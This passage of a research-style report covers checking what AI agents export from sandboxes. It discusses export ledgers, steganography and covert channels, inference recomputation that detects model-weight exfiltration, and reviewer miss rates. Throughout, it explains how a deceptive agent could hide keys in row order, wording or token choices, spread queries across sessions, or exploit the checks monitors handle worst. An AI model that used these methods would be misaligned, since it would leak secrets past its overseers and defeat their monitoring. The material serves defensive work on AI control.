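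To catch a disclosure spread across several outputs, the reviewer has to check the combined result. For code, a test system could apply all the recent and pending changes, run the program with invented customer details and search every public folder for them. For messages, software could join everything sent to the same audience during a task and scan the combined text. The reviewer could also ask a language model what a reader would learn from the whole collection, though the model would need the same error testing as any other checker.

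An attacker can easily evade a limit on questions per user or session by using more users or sessions. In Asghar and Kaafar's test on the invented data, recovering one column at 400 questions per count took about 43,000 questions. With a cap of 1,000 questions per account, an attacker would need about 43 accounts. A person who registered that many might attract attention, but a company may start thousands of agent sessions a day, each with its own identity, so a few dozen asking related questions could look normal.

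### A shared ledger of exports

*Secure Databases*, another paper from 1979, identified the underlying weakness of ordinary access controls, which is that they have "no notion of a history of information already given out". A company that uses agents could keep that history in a shared ledger that records every export from every sandbox and that the agents can't alter.

| The ledger records | The checker can use it to |
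|---|---|
| A full copy of the export | Join fragments and compare tables |
| The destination and who can read it | Find everything the same reader could combine |
| The agent, session, account and person responsible | Group exports that come from one task |
| The files and records the agent had opened | Find other exports based on the same data |
| The privacy budget spent | Stop several agents from overspending together |
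| Refused attempts | Notice an agent that is trying variations |

When an agent asks to export something, the checker would look up earlier exports that share both a data source and a possible reader. A comment on a public project would count towards what every outsider knows, while a message to the finance team would count only towards what that team knows. The ledger also has to handle requests one at a time, or reserve room for each under the disclosure limit before answering. Otherwise, two agents could ask at the same moment and both be approved when there is room for only one.

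A ledger narrows the search but doesn't solve the problem of combinations. A popular dataset might still have thousands of related exports. The company could search only the last 30 days of exports, but an attacker could wait longer than that. It could keep short summaries of older exports, but those might omit the details needed to detect a disclosure. A ledger of full copies is itself a valuable target, so the company has to protect it at least as well as the most sensitive export it contains.

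The ledger can also cause false blocks. Once a company has published the average salary of 20 people, it may have to refuse to publish the average for 21, even if a later project needs the figure for the larger group. The order of requests then determines which results people get, so a trivial early export can block an important later one.

Even a refusal can disclose information. Suppose a company has published the highest salary in a team, £90,000, and an agent asks for the highest salary in the team without Bob. A checker that looks at the answer might allow it if it is still £90,000, since Bob's salary would remain uncertain, and refuse if it is lower, since that would show that Bob earns £90,000. An agent that knows this rule learns Bob's salary from the refusal. The checker can avoid this by deciding from the question and the earlier answers alone, but it would then have to refuse this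 question every time, even when the answer would have been harmless.

Finally, a ledger covers only the exits the company has connected to it. It wouldn't include messages on an unsanctioned board like the one OpenAI's agents used, another company's publications, or what a reader already knows about the people in the data. If someone outside already has the average for the 20 colleagues, the average for 21 will reveal the extra person's salary even though the ledger shows no earlier export.

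## Can an output that looks clean carry hidden information?

A ledger of exports lets a checker compare everything an agent has sent, except what the checker can't see. Steganography is hiding a message in content that looks ordinary, such as a table, a photograph or a paragraph of text. The sender hides the message on purpose, unlike the police employee who overlooked a spreadsheet tab or a model whose lists of numbers happen to pass on a love of owls. In some conditions, no examination of the content can reveal the message, but a checker can still limit how much an output could hide.

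### The prisoners' problem

In 1983 Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, described the problem using two prisoners planning an escape. The warden lets them exchange letters but reads every one, and will put both in solitary confinement if he finds a coded message. Their letters must therefore look innocent and still convey the plan. In output checking, the checker is the warden, and the prisoners are the exporter and an accomplice outside.

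*The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984) showed that prisoners whose letters are read by a warden could hide messages in the codes that prove a letter is genuine. The warden accepts these codes because he can still read the letter. The prisoners can use some of a code's bits for a secret message and leave the rest for authentication. With a 20-bit code, a forger has about one chance in a million of guessing correctly. If the prisoners use ten of the bits for their message, the forger's chance rises to about one in a thousand, but the visible letter doesn't change. Simmons's *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* adds that detecting such a channel can be as hard as breaking the cipher behind the code.

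Agents' exports often contain random-looking strings, such as digital signatures and random identifiers. A checker can't tell by looking whether one is really random, so it is safer for software outside the sandbox to generate them.

### When does hiding leave no trace?

A warden who reads many letters can also look for statistical oddities. In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed a way to measure how much they would reveal. It compares the probability of each possible output x in ordinary content, P(x), with its probability in content that carries hidden messages, Q(x). The measure is the relative entropy:

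D = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x) / Q(x))

The closer D is to zero, the less evidence each output provides. Suppose an agent's status reports normally end with "done" half the time and "finished" the other half, and hidden messages change the split to 60% and 40%. D is then about 0.03 bits, and each report shifts the odds by about 2% on average. But if the checker knows both splits, about 340 reports are typically enough to favour the right explanation by 1,000 to one.

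Hiding is perfectly secure when D is exactly zero, meaning that altered and ordinary content have the same distribution (*Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions*, 2024). Wang and Moulin point out in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* that no statistical test can then reliably detect the message.

Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, proved that a procedure for hiding messages is perfectly secure exactly when it comes from a coupling. A coupling links two random quantities without changing the probabilities for either one alone. For example, if two fair coins always land the same way, each still shows heads half the time, and someone who sees only one coin can't detect the link. A secret message and an ordinary-looking output can be linked in the same way. The most efficient perfectly secure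 procedures use a minimum-entropy coupling, which leaves as little randomness as possible in the linked pair.

If the content of outputs with hidden messages follows exactly the same distribution as ordinary content, a larger sample, a better statistical test or a more capable AI reviewer won't help detect the messages. To achieve this, the exporter has to know the ordinary distribution exactly. Nobody knows the exact probability that a human analyst would write a particular sentence, so a message hidden in imitation human prose may leave traces. But a language model calculates the probability of each possible next word, so anyone who runs the model can know its distribution.

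According to *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026), the 2022 method also sometimes corrupts the hidden message, and it needs a lot of computation when it considers a model's whole vocabulary. A checker shouldn't depend on these problems, because later methods may avoid them. Tests in 2025 and 2026 suggest that current models can hide short messages in some conditions, though the results depend heavily on the set-up.

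### Counting the free choices

A checker who can't detect a hidden message may still be able to calculate the longest one that would fit. If an exporter can choose freely among N versions of an output, the choice can carry log₂ N bits. Suppose a table has 64 rows, one for each of a company's offices, and the rows can go in any order. There are 64 options for the first row, 63 for the second and so on, which makes 64! possible orders, a number with 90 digits:

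log₂(64!) ≈ 296 bits

An agent can hide information in the order of a table's rows. A table of as few as 58 offices can be ordered in enough ways to encode a 256-bit encryption key, which is a common type. Every figure in the table could be correct, and the table could pass every disclosure test. If the airlock sorts the offices alphabetically, the order can't carry hidden information because only one order is possible.

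The exporter must not choose the sorting rule. An exporter that can sort an eight-column table by any column, in ascending or descending order, has 16 options, which can carry four bits. That is too little for a key, but choices of column names, date formats, unnecessary decimal places and the time of sending can add to it.

An output can carry hidden information in the choices its exporter is free to make. If the output is a simple table, software can count most of these choices. Nobody can list all the acceptable wordings of a written report, so any estimate of how much information it could hide will be rough.

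An exporter who wants to avoid suspicion can hide less data than the raw count would allow. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) shows that, for certain kinds of source, perfectly secure hiding can carry nearly as many bits as the entropy (average unpredictability) of the ordinary content. Suppose 99% of a company's office tables are alphabetical and the rest are in random order. The entropy of the order is then only about three bits per table, so an exporter who kept to this pattern would need about 84 tables, on average, to send a 256-bit key. Consistent habits can therefore limit how much an exporter hides, even before the company enforces a format.

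### Fixed formats, rounding and rewriting

Sorting a list of offices loses almost no useful information, but sometimes the order matters, as when an agent lists software bugs by urgency. The airlock could require an urgency score for each bug and sort by that, with a fixed rule for ties, but the agent would still choose the scores. A formatting program can standardise the spacing and layout of code without changing what the code does, but it leaves the names, comments and structure, which give an agent many more choices.

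The tools that rebuild files can apply a fixed format at the same time, but any message in the declared values survives.

Rounding, which enclaves already apply to counts to protect patients, can remove some of these messages. Suppose the 64-row table contains an average for each office, with four more decimal places than readers need. Each extra digit can carry up to log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so the 256 extra digits could carry about 850 bits. Rounding removes those digits, but the lost precision matters to a researcher comparing two nearly equal results. An exporter could still change one of the remaining digits, but that would make the figure wrong, and rerunning the analysis could expose it.

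Rewriting does something similar to text. During the Second World War, US postal censors deleted lovers' X's from letters, moved the hands of watches in parcels and rephrased telegrams. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" The exact word apparently mattered to the recipient for a reason the censor couldn't see.

A company could have a second language model rewrite an agent's reports. This would disrupt a hidden message that depended on exact wording, but might leave one that depended on which facts the agent included. Rewriting could also introduce mistakes. A small change may be harmless in a progress update but not in a contract or a prescription, and rewritten code may stop working. The second model's choices could also carry a hidden message, so the company would have to protect that model from the attacker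 too.

### How slow is slow enough?

A cap on volume limits how much an exporter can hide, whatever the method. The US Department of Defense took this approach to covert channels, the unintended routes by which programs can pass information. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the department's 1980s standard for secure computers, classed rates above 100 bits per second as high because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It considered rates below one bit per second acceptable in most settings, since removing every slow channel could be very expensive. It also recommended that systems be able to record the use of channels faster than one bit in ten seconds.

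These limits came from the technology of the time and the cost of doing better, and they took no account of the size of the secret. A one-terabyte file of model weights contains 8 trillion bits, which makes it about 31 billion times as long as a 256-bit key:

| Hidden bits per second | 64-bit key | 256-bit key | One-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 seconds | 2.6 seconds | 2,500 years |
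| 1 | 64 seconds | 4 minutes | 250,000 years |
| 0.1 | 11 minutes | 43 minutes | 2.5 million years |
| 0.002 | 9 hours | 36 hours | 127 million years |

A model stolen at the "high" rate of 100 bits per second would be obsolete long before the thief had all of it. But even at the "acceptable" rate of one bit per second, a thief could steal the larger key in about four minutes, and most passwords in less.

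Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, criticised fixed limits for this reason. He considered 10,000 bits per second tolerable for a system that processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images. A covert channel at that rate would leak only about 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the total, and an audit would probably detect it if it ran for long. But for a system whose 64-bit keys last for an eight-hour session, even 0.1 bits per second is too fast, and he suggested 0.002.

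Moskowitz and Kang (1994) showed in *Covert Channels* that a long-run average can be misleading too. A channel might take one second to send the first bit, two to send the second, four to send the third, and so on. Its average rate falls towards zero, but it delivers four bits in the first 15 seconds. Another channel might send 100 bits at once and then only noise, so its long-run rate is also zero. They proposed a "small message criterion", which sets limits according to the length of the message, the time it takes to send and how accurately it arrives.

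Slowing a covert channel can also slow honest work. Moskowitz and Kang consider a shared database in which an update succeeds only if every user approves it, so one user's votes can carry a message to another, and random vetoes obscure that message. By their formulas, if each of 15 users vetoes 10% of updates at random, the channel's capacity falls by about 85%, but an honest user needs about five attempts per update. If each user vetoes 20%, the capacity falls by about 97% and an honest user needs about 28 attempts.

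Some measures slow the system much less. Gligor reports that blurring the clocks available to programs, to make timing-based signals less precise, slowed one computer by only 5–6%. Recording suspicious activity has an even smaller effect on speed, but investigators can't tell from the records what leaked if the sender encrypted it.

A cap on output size works best when the secret is large and the legitimate output is small. A sandbox that holds model weights and exports only a daily summary could have a limit of a few kilobytes, which is far too little to steal the weights. The same limit would not protect a 256-bit key, which fits in 64 hexadecimal characters. The cap also has to apply to the combined size of all an agent's exports.

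### Recomputing a model's answers

A company that sells access to a language model can't set a tight cap on its output, because it has to send customers huge amounts of text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who has taken over one of the servers that run the model. The attacker replaces some words in the answers to customers so that the answers secretly carry the model's weights to an accomplice.

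Recomputation removes most of the choices that this attacker needs. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the server picks one with the help of random numbers. Those numbers come from a starting value called a seed. Running the same prompt again normally gives a different answer, but with the same seed it gives nearly the same one. The defence has three steps:

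- A trusted system logs every prompt, answer and seed.
- A separate verification server takes a random sample of the answers and calculates which token the model should have picked at each position.
- Security staff investigate if the differences are larger than normal.

The verification server can check a whole answer in one pass, which is typically three to ten times as fast as generating it again token by token. It can't require an exact match, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. In Rinberg and colleagues' experiments, this left the right token uncertain at about 2% of positions. The server therefore estimates how likely each token was, given the seed and the usual numerical noise. An attacker who wants to avoid detection has to choose among the tokens the server would accept.

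On a model called Qwen3-30B-A3B, this reduced the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5%. Stealing a one-terabyte model through about a terabyte of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. Rinberg and colleagues calculated the 0.5% as an upper limit and expect real attackers to hide much less. But 0.5% of that traffic is still 5 gigabytes a day, enough for more than 150 million 256-bit keys. The result is useful against the theft of weights but gives almost no assurance that a password is safe.

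The paper gives two different false-positive rates, below 10⁻² (1%) in the abstract and 10⁻² percent (0.01%) in the list of contributions. If the rate applies to each token and errors are independent, about 5% of harmless 500-token answers would contain a false alarm at 0.01%, and more than 99% would at 1%.

The defence also depends on several assumptions:

- The attacker has no other way out, such as varying the time between answers.
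- The verification server is honest and doesn't leak the weights itself.
- Nobody can alter the logs or send an answer that bypasses them.
- The attacker can't predict which answers the server will check.
- The attacker can't choose or influence the random numbers.

Rinberg and colleagues are inconsistent about the last assumption. Their main threat model allows outside attackers to choose the seeds, but in an appendix they rule this out and warn that the protection weakens sharply if attackers can do so. A company that lets customers set their own seeds would need to resolve this inconsistency before relying on the protection.

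Checking a random sample of answers costs less than checking all of them. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one, although the server still has to recognise it. A thief needs many answers to carry out a model's weights, so it may be enough to check for this after the answers have been sent. But a password might leave in the first answer, so the company would have to hold every answer until the server had checked it.

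For agents, the most serious limitation of recomputation is that it detects interference with the model's output but not a message that the model itself hid there. If a manipulated agent writes a report with a secret in its wording, the verification server will run the same model on the same prompt and get the same report. Rinberg and colleagues say their scheme doesn't cover a model that reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour.

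### Very slow leaks

Rinberg and colleagues let each company decide how many suspicious tokens should trigger an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested the simplest rule, which is to raise an alarm at the first token that the 2025 method classes as dangerous. Within 250 answers, this rule raised an alarm on at least 98% of harmless sequences for every model they tried. It caught none of the sequences from an attacker who didn't know the seed.

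Their own monitor combines weak evidence from many answers. They first measure how often, and by how much, harmless answers differ from their recomputed versions. After each answer, the monitor multiplies its evidence score by a number above or below 1, and it raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. The chance of it ever raising a false alarm is below 1%, provided that the prompts, the model and the servers stay similar to those measured at the start.

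This monitor always caught the attacker who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knows the seed can make changes that look more like numerical noise. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor caught every sequence in which such an attacker hid about 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it caught none within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token.

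At 0.030 bits per token, a one-terabyte model would take about 260 trillion tokens to steal. A 256-bit key would take about 8,400 tokens, or roughly 30 answers of the average length in the experiment, so the attacker could finish long before the 250th answer. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that their method may slow the theft of weights but can't stop small secrets from leaking.

The safest way to protect a short secret, such as a key, is to keep it out of the sandbox, for example by giving the agent only a placeholder. If the agent must have the key, the company can replace it often. A 256-bit key that expires after an hour would be useless to a thief who needed 36 hours to receive it. The key should expire well before a thief could receive all of it, because a thief who has most of a key may be able to guess the rest.

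## How often do checkers get it wrong?

No research enclave appears to have published a false-release rate (the share of harmful exports that its checkers let out). Enclaves count requests, delays and known breaches, and a few statistical offices have audited their checking, but none of these figures measures how much the checkers missed. The closest measurements of human error are of lawyers who sort documents for lawsuits and assessors who judge documents for search-engine research. Most of the lawyers' disputed decisions turned out to be plain mistakes, and the assessors often judged two copies of the same document differently.

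### What enclaves count

The number of outputs the first checker stops, which SACRO's consensus statement suggests counting, isn't enough to calculate a miss rate. A checker who stops 40 harmful outputs in a year may have missed one or 360. The count also rises when researchers submit more harmful outputs, even if the checker is no more careful than before.

The 2024 manual by Green and colleagues lists 28 measures that practitioners suggested. Most concern workload, delays or researchers' behaviour, such as the size of outputs and the time to a first response. Only one directly counts checkers' misses, by recording how many outputs one checker missed and another caught. False blocks are no better documented. Green and colleagues write that the evidence so far suggests checking doesn't block useful results, but also that over-protection is difficult to monitor.

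Statistics Canada's *Audit of Research Data Centres Program* (2010) covered 24 centres where the agency's own analysts check what researchers take away. The auditors inspected five centres and concluded that staff applied the checks rigorously and consistently, and that "no unwanted disclosures were observed". They didn't report how many outputs they had examined, so it's unclear how much evidence supports the finding.

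Statistics Canada's *Audit of Research Data Centres Universities Calgary and Lethbridge* (2011) explains the method in more detail. The auditors randomly sampled research contracts and looked at the researchers' request forms, the output files and the analyst's disclosure assessments. Seeing those assessments may have made the auditors less likely to disagree with them. The report gives sample sizes for other tests (21 and 26 of the 182 contracts) but not for this one.

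The auditors also found working USB ports on 11 of the 14 workstations at Calgary, and a fax machine in a meeting room that researchers could use. The centre had no reports of anyone removing data without permission. But a researcher could have copied a file without any analyst seeing it, and a false-release rate would not include that copy because it covers only exports that go through the check.

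In Denmark, where researchers approve their own releases, the figures cover only breaches that led to a sanction. Statistics Denmark's *Kvartalsrapport om datasikkerhed og leveringstider i FSE 1. kvartal 2021* (2021) reported three breaches that led the office to close an institution's access temporarily, and its *Kvartalsrapport 4. kvartal 2023* reported none. Under the office's sanction rules, an isolated breach of the disclosure-control rules brings no sanction, so a researcher could release an unsafe table without adding to the count.

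The penalties have also changed. Statistics Denmark's *Årsrapport 2023* describes a policy, published in April 2024, under which only the user responsible for a minor breach loses access to the project. The institution loses access only later, or if the breach is more serious. A fall in the number of closed institutions after that date could therefore reflect the new policy. Calculating a rate would also require the number of exported files. *Årsrapport 2022* had sections on exported files and rule breaches, but the contents list of *Årsrapport for Forskningsservice 2025* (2026) includes neither.

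### Lawyers: error or difference of opinion?

In a US lawsuit, one side can require the other to hand over its documents on a topic, and reviewers read large collections to find them. Two reviewers rarely pick the same set. In *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, Grossman and Cormack (2012) investigated whether the cause is ambiguous documents or reviewers' mistakes.

In a 2009 exercise organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, law students and contract lawyers judged 49,285 documents against seven invented requests. Teams testing search systems on the same documents could appeal any decision. The senior lawyer who had written the guidelines for the relevant request ruled on each appeal. The teams appealed 2,976 decisions and won 2,652 (89%).

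Grossman and Cormack judged up to 50 of the overturned decisions from each category again, expecting most to be borderline. In nearly 90% of cases they thought the senior lawyer was clearly right and the first reviewer clearly wrong. In about 5% the senior lawyer was clearly wrong, and about 5% were arguable. In one clear mistake, a reviewer misjudged an email containing the phrase "rip it to shreds" in a search for documents about shredding evidence. One of the arguable cases was a message about deleting spare copies of a list.

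Even the experts were inconsistent. Grossman, the senior lawyer for one request, judged ten documents again without seeing her earlier decisions. She repeated her decision on five, reversed it on three and called two arguable. These ten were unusually hard, because they were the ones on which Cormack had disagreed with her or thought the answer arguable.

The published counts also allow a rough miss rate for each request, provided that the decisions nobody appealed were correct:

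| Subject of the request | Relevant documents, after appeals | Missed by the first reviewers | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 341 | 101 | 30% |
| Deals under an accounting standard | 2,097 | 469 | 22% |
| Financial forecasts | 248 | 186 | 75% |
| Destroying or keeping documents | 224 | 169 | 75% |
| Energy schedules and bids | 799 | 50 | 6% |
| Contacts with financial analysts | 185 | 0 | 0% |
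| Football and gambling | 1,040 | 125 | 12% |
| All seven | 4,934 | 1,100 | 22% |

The reviewers also marked 1,552 of 42,365 irrelevant documents as relevant, a false-alarm rate of 3.7%. Grossman and Cormack warn against using their results to estimate error rates for the whole collection. The organisers had deliberately chosen many documents on which the search systems disagreed, and the appeals then picked out the most disputed decisions. The zero in the table may mean only that nobody appealed those misses.

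For output checking, the variation between requests matters more than the average. Reviewers missed 6% of the relevant documents on one subject and 75% on two others, so an enclave that tested its checkers only on simple tables of counts would learn little about how well they check charts or models.

The same errors can also look much smaller with a different denominator. The 1,100 missed documents were 22% of the relevant documents but only 2.6% of the documents the first reviewers had marked irrelevant. If an enclave re-examined its released exports and found 2.6% of them harmful, its checkers might have missed a fifth of all harmful exports, or far more.

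The lawyers looked for documents on a subject, while an output checker looks for something a reader could work out. A legal reviewer can usually decide from the document alone, but an output checker may need to see an earlier release or the counts behind a table. But an output checker can also ask the researcher for an explanation, and many of the tests are arithmetic with a definite answer.

People can disagree even when a question has a definite answer. Grossman and Cormack asked 11 specialists in legal document review to pick out, without a ruler, which of 25 drawings of the letter T were taller than they were wide. The specialists' accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%, although height and width differed by more than 5% in every drawing.

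### The same document judged twice

Researchers can also find errors without an expert to rule on them. *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements* (Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson, 2011) looked for near-identical documents in collections used to test search engines. The duplicates were mostly repeated news stories and copied web pages. Assessors had judged each document's relevance to a topic, so a consistent assessor should have given both copies the same mark.

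Across five sets of relevance judgements, judges marked one copy relevant and the other irrelevant in 15–19% of duplicate pairs. In the largest set, they did so for 2,346 of 12,484 pairs. When that set's three grades of relevance (none, partial and high) are counted separately, the judgements differed for 24% of pairs. A manual check of one collection found that only about 3% of the supposed duplicates it examined weren't duplicates, too few to explain the disagreement.

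These percentages are not miss rates, because Scholer and colleagues counted only pairs in which the assessor had marked at least one copy relevant. A simple model gives an idea of the miss rate. Suppose that every document in these pairs really was relevant, and that an assessor missed each one independently with probability m. The share of counted pairs with different marks would then be

2m(1 − m) / (1 − m²) = 2m / (1 + m)

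If 15% of the pairs disagree, m is about 8%. If 19% disagree, it is about 10%. The true figure could be lower if some disagreements came from marking irrelevant documents as relevant.

The true error rate could also be higher, because the method can't detect a mistake that an assessor makes every time. A checker who doesn't know about dominance, for example, would approve the same unsafe total whenever it came up. Output checkers may be more consistent than these assessors on simple tables, because a minimum cell count is a clearer criterion than relevance. An enclave could test this by sending its checkers an old request again with the names and layout changed.

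### What an error rate does to a queue

The number of harmful exports that get out depends on both the checker and how many exports are harmful in the first place. Suppose 50 of 10,000 exports are harmful, and a checker misses 20% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The checker catches 40 harmful exports and releases 10. It also flags 199 of the 9,950 harmless ones, so only 40 of its 239 flags, about one in six, are correct.

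With the same checker and a different number of harmful exports, the results are:

| Harmful exports in 10,000 | Harmful exports released | Harmful exports caught | Harmless exports flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 200 | 2% |
| 50 | 10 | 40 | 199 | 17% |
| 500 | 100 | 400 | 190 | 68% |

This checker would look much better in a test where half the files are harmful. It would flag 4,000 of 5,000 harmful files and 100 of 5,000 harmless ones, so 98% of its flags would be right. In a queue where harmful files are rare, a much larger share of its flags would be false alarms than the test suggested.

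Overall accuracy is a poor guide for the same reason. With 50 harmful exports among 10,000 decisions, the checker makes 209 mistakes, so it is 97.9% accurate. A program that approved everything would be 99.5% accurate.

A company might have a person review only the flagged exports. At ten minutes each, 239 flags would take about 40 hours, compared with nearly 1,700 hours for all 10,000 exports. The review would clear most of the false blocks, but the person would not see the ten harmful exports that the software had released. If the person also missed 20% of the harmful exports among the flags, another eight would get out, for a total of 18.

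Retries raise the risk further, because an agent may submit a new version after a checker refuses its export. If the checker has a 20% chance of missing each harmful version, the chance that at least one of three gets out is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. With ten versions, it is 89%. These figures assume that each miss is independent of the others. If the checker always gives the same answer to the same file, resubmitting that file won't help the agent, but rewording it might.

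### Seeded tests

In a seeded test, the operator measures misses directly by slipping a known harmful export into the ordinary queue and recording whether the checker stops it. Scholer and colleagues note that planting test items is common with online crowd workers, and that employers distrust the other answers of workers who fail them. The practice is uncommon with the trained assessors who judge documents for search research.

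For an enclave, the procedure could work like this:

- Staff who don't check outputs make harmful files from invented records, so that a miss exposes nobody.
- They cover several kinds of problem, such as a low count, a dominant firm, a hidden worksheet and a table that is unsafe only next to an earlier one.
- They also make harmless files that look risky, to measure false blocks.
- They submit the files under ordinary project names, at ordinary times.
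- The airlock holds back every planted file after the decision, even if the checker approves it.

The planted files have to resemble real requests. If every planted table contains an obvious count of one, checkers will score well and still miss subtler problems. Checkers may also learn to recognise the planted files, for instance by an unfamiliar researcher's name, and check them more carefully than the rest.

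A small test gives a rough estimate of the miss rate. If a checker catches 40 of 50 planted files, the measured miss rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 33%. If it catches 400 of 500, the interval narrows to about 17–24%. An enclave that wants separate rates for tables, charts and models needs a test of that size for each.

A perfect score is also easy to misread. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves at least a 5% chance of a perfect score is the 95% upper bound:

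(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A checker that misses nothing in 30 tests could still have a miss rate as high as about 10%. Lowering that upper bound to 1% takes 300 tests without a miss, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000.

By the same rule, a small audit can establish little. Suppose the auditors at Calgary and Lethbridge had examined 26 contracts for disclosures, the size of their largest reported sample, and found none. Up to 11.5% of the contracts could still have involved an unsafe release. This bound also assumes that the auditors would have recognised every disclosure they saw.

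Software can take thousands of seeded tests in an afternoon, so a low bound on the miss rate is much easier to establish for a program than for a person. But the tests have to differ from one another. If a developer generates 3,000 files by putting different passwords into the same template, a scanner that recognises the template will catch all of them. The result would support a bound of 0.1% for that template, but it would be almost no evidence about whether the scanner catches a password split across two lines.

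### Checking released exports again

Seeded tests use artificial files. To look for mistakes on real ones, an enclave can have an expert recheck a random sample of released exports. The expert shouldn't know what the first checker decided, or even that the exports have already been released. The enclave can hide this by mixing the sample with new requests and with old ones the first checker refused.

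Harmful exports are rare among the released ones, so a random sample can easily miss them. In the example with 50 harmful exports, the checker releases 9,761 exports, of which ten are harmful. A random sample of 300 released exports would have about a 73% chance of containing none of the ten. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the expert would have to check about 2,500.

Sampling more heavily where problems are likely reduces the number of checks needed. Suppose eight of the ten harmful exports are among 1,000 tables about businesses. A random sample of 300 of those tables has about a 94% chance of including at least one harmful table. When the enclave calculates its overall rate, it has to correct for the uneven sampling by counting each harmful table in this sample as about 3.3.

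The expert will make mistakes too. An expert who wrongly flags 2% of harmless exports would flag about six in a sample of 300, which may exceed the number of real problems. Someone therefore has to settle each disagreement, preferably with the original records. An enclave could also run software such as ACRO over old analyses and have people examine only the failures. That would find low counts and dominance with little effort, but it would miss problems that depend on context.

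Re-review must also cover refused exports to measure the miss rate, which is the share of harmful exports that the checker released. If reviewers find ten harmful exports among those released, the miss rate is 20% if the checker correctly stopped 40 others, but 50% if it correctly stopped only ten. Reviewing the refused exports also shows which ones were blocked by mistake.

Enclaves with two independent checkers, such as OpenSAFELY, have a third source of evidence in the overlap between what each checker catches. Suppose each checker catches 40 harmful exports, including 32 that both catch. The second checker caught 80% of what the first one caught, which suggests that each catches about 80% of all harmful exports. The estimated total is 40 × 40 / 32, or 50. Together they caught 48, so about two got past both.

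This estimate is too low if both checkers tend to miss the same kinds of harmful export. If each caught 40 and 38 of those were the same, the formula would give a total of about 42, which is how many they caught between them. They would conclude that they had missed nothing, even if eight harmful exports of a kind neither recognises had left. The method also can't work when the second checker sees only what the first has approved, the arrangement the 2024 manual recommends.

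### Rates against a deceptive exporter

All these methods estimate how a checker performs on a particular mixture of exports. That mixture is fairly stable when problems are accidental, because researchers keep making the same few mistakes. But a deceptive exporter can choose the kind of export the checker handles worst.

Suppose a company measures its checker on three kinds of harmful export:

| Kind of harmful export | Share of accidents | Miss rate |
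|---|---|---|
| Password in a file | 60% | 5% |
| Customer details in a table | 35% | 10% |
| Confidential fact in ordinary prose | 5% | 90% |

The average miss rate for accidents is 11%. An exporter who knows that the checker often misses prose will write prose every time and succeed 90% of the time. The company's measurement was correct, and a larger sample of accidents would give the same 11%.

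How often an automatic monitor misses hidden data can depend on what the attacker knows. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' monitor caught every attacker who didn't know the language model's random seed, but on one model it caught none of those who did. A detection rate for this monitor is meaningless without a description of the attacker.

The 3/n rule fails against a deceptive exporter too, because it assumes future exports will resemble a random draw from the tests. A scanner might catch all 3,000 planted passwords and still miss every password written backwards.

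A company can measure this risk by having hired testers or another AI agent try to beat the checker. The testers should know as much about the checker as a real attacker might learn, get the same explanations when it refuses an export, and have as many attempts. The company can then report how many testers got a planted secret out and how many attempts they needed. If ten testers all fail, that is useful evidence about the methods they tried, but a better attacker might still succeed.

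## Why do reviewers miss things, and does a second reviewer help?

Reviewers can miss a harmful export because their attention drifts, because harmful exports are rare, because a program has already passed the file, or because they are used to clicking "approve". The evidence is strong for rarity and habit, but weaker for tiredness than one would expect from many workplace rules. A second reviewer helps less than simple arithmetic suggests, because two reviewers often miss the same things.

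### Does attention fade during a shift?

During the Second World War, radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on duty. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a phone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed this decline, but urging people to pay attention made no difference.

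The decline is much harder to find in skilled work. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) studied 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women in England. The share of cancers they found did not change over 200 women in a row, which took most experts more than two hours. They also got faster, from 74 seconds per woman to 55, and recalled fewer women for further tests (from 4.7% to 3.2%), mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. An earlier Norwegian study did find a small decline, with experts detecting about 5% fewer cancers by the 100th case.

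EU rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray viewing. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) found no decline over 60 minutes of simulated screening, with or without breaks. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues then followed screeners at work for four months (*Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, 2023). Those who could work for up to an hour and choose their own breaks detected as many planted threats as those on 20-minute shifts.

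An enclave's output checkers are more like the mammogram experts than Mackworth's observers, because they set their own pace and can stop when they need to. Someone who has to answer an agent's permission requests as they appear has less control over the pace.

### Rare problems are easier to miss

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search images for a target. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

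People might miss more because they become worse at telling targets from other things, or because they demand more evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory separates the two. It measures ability as

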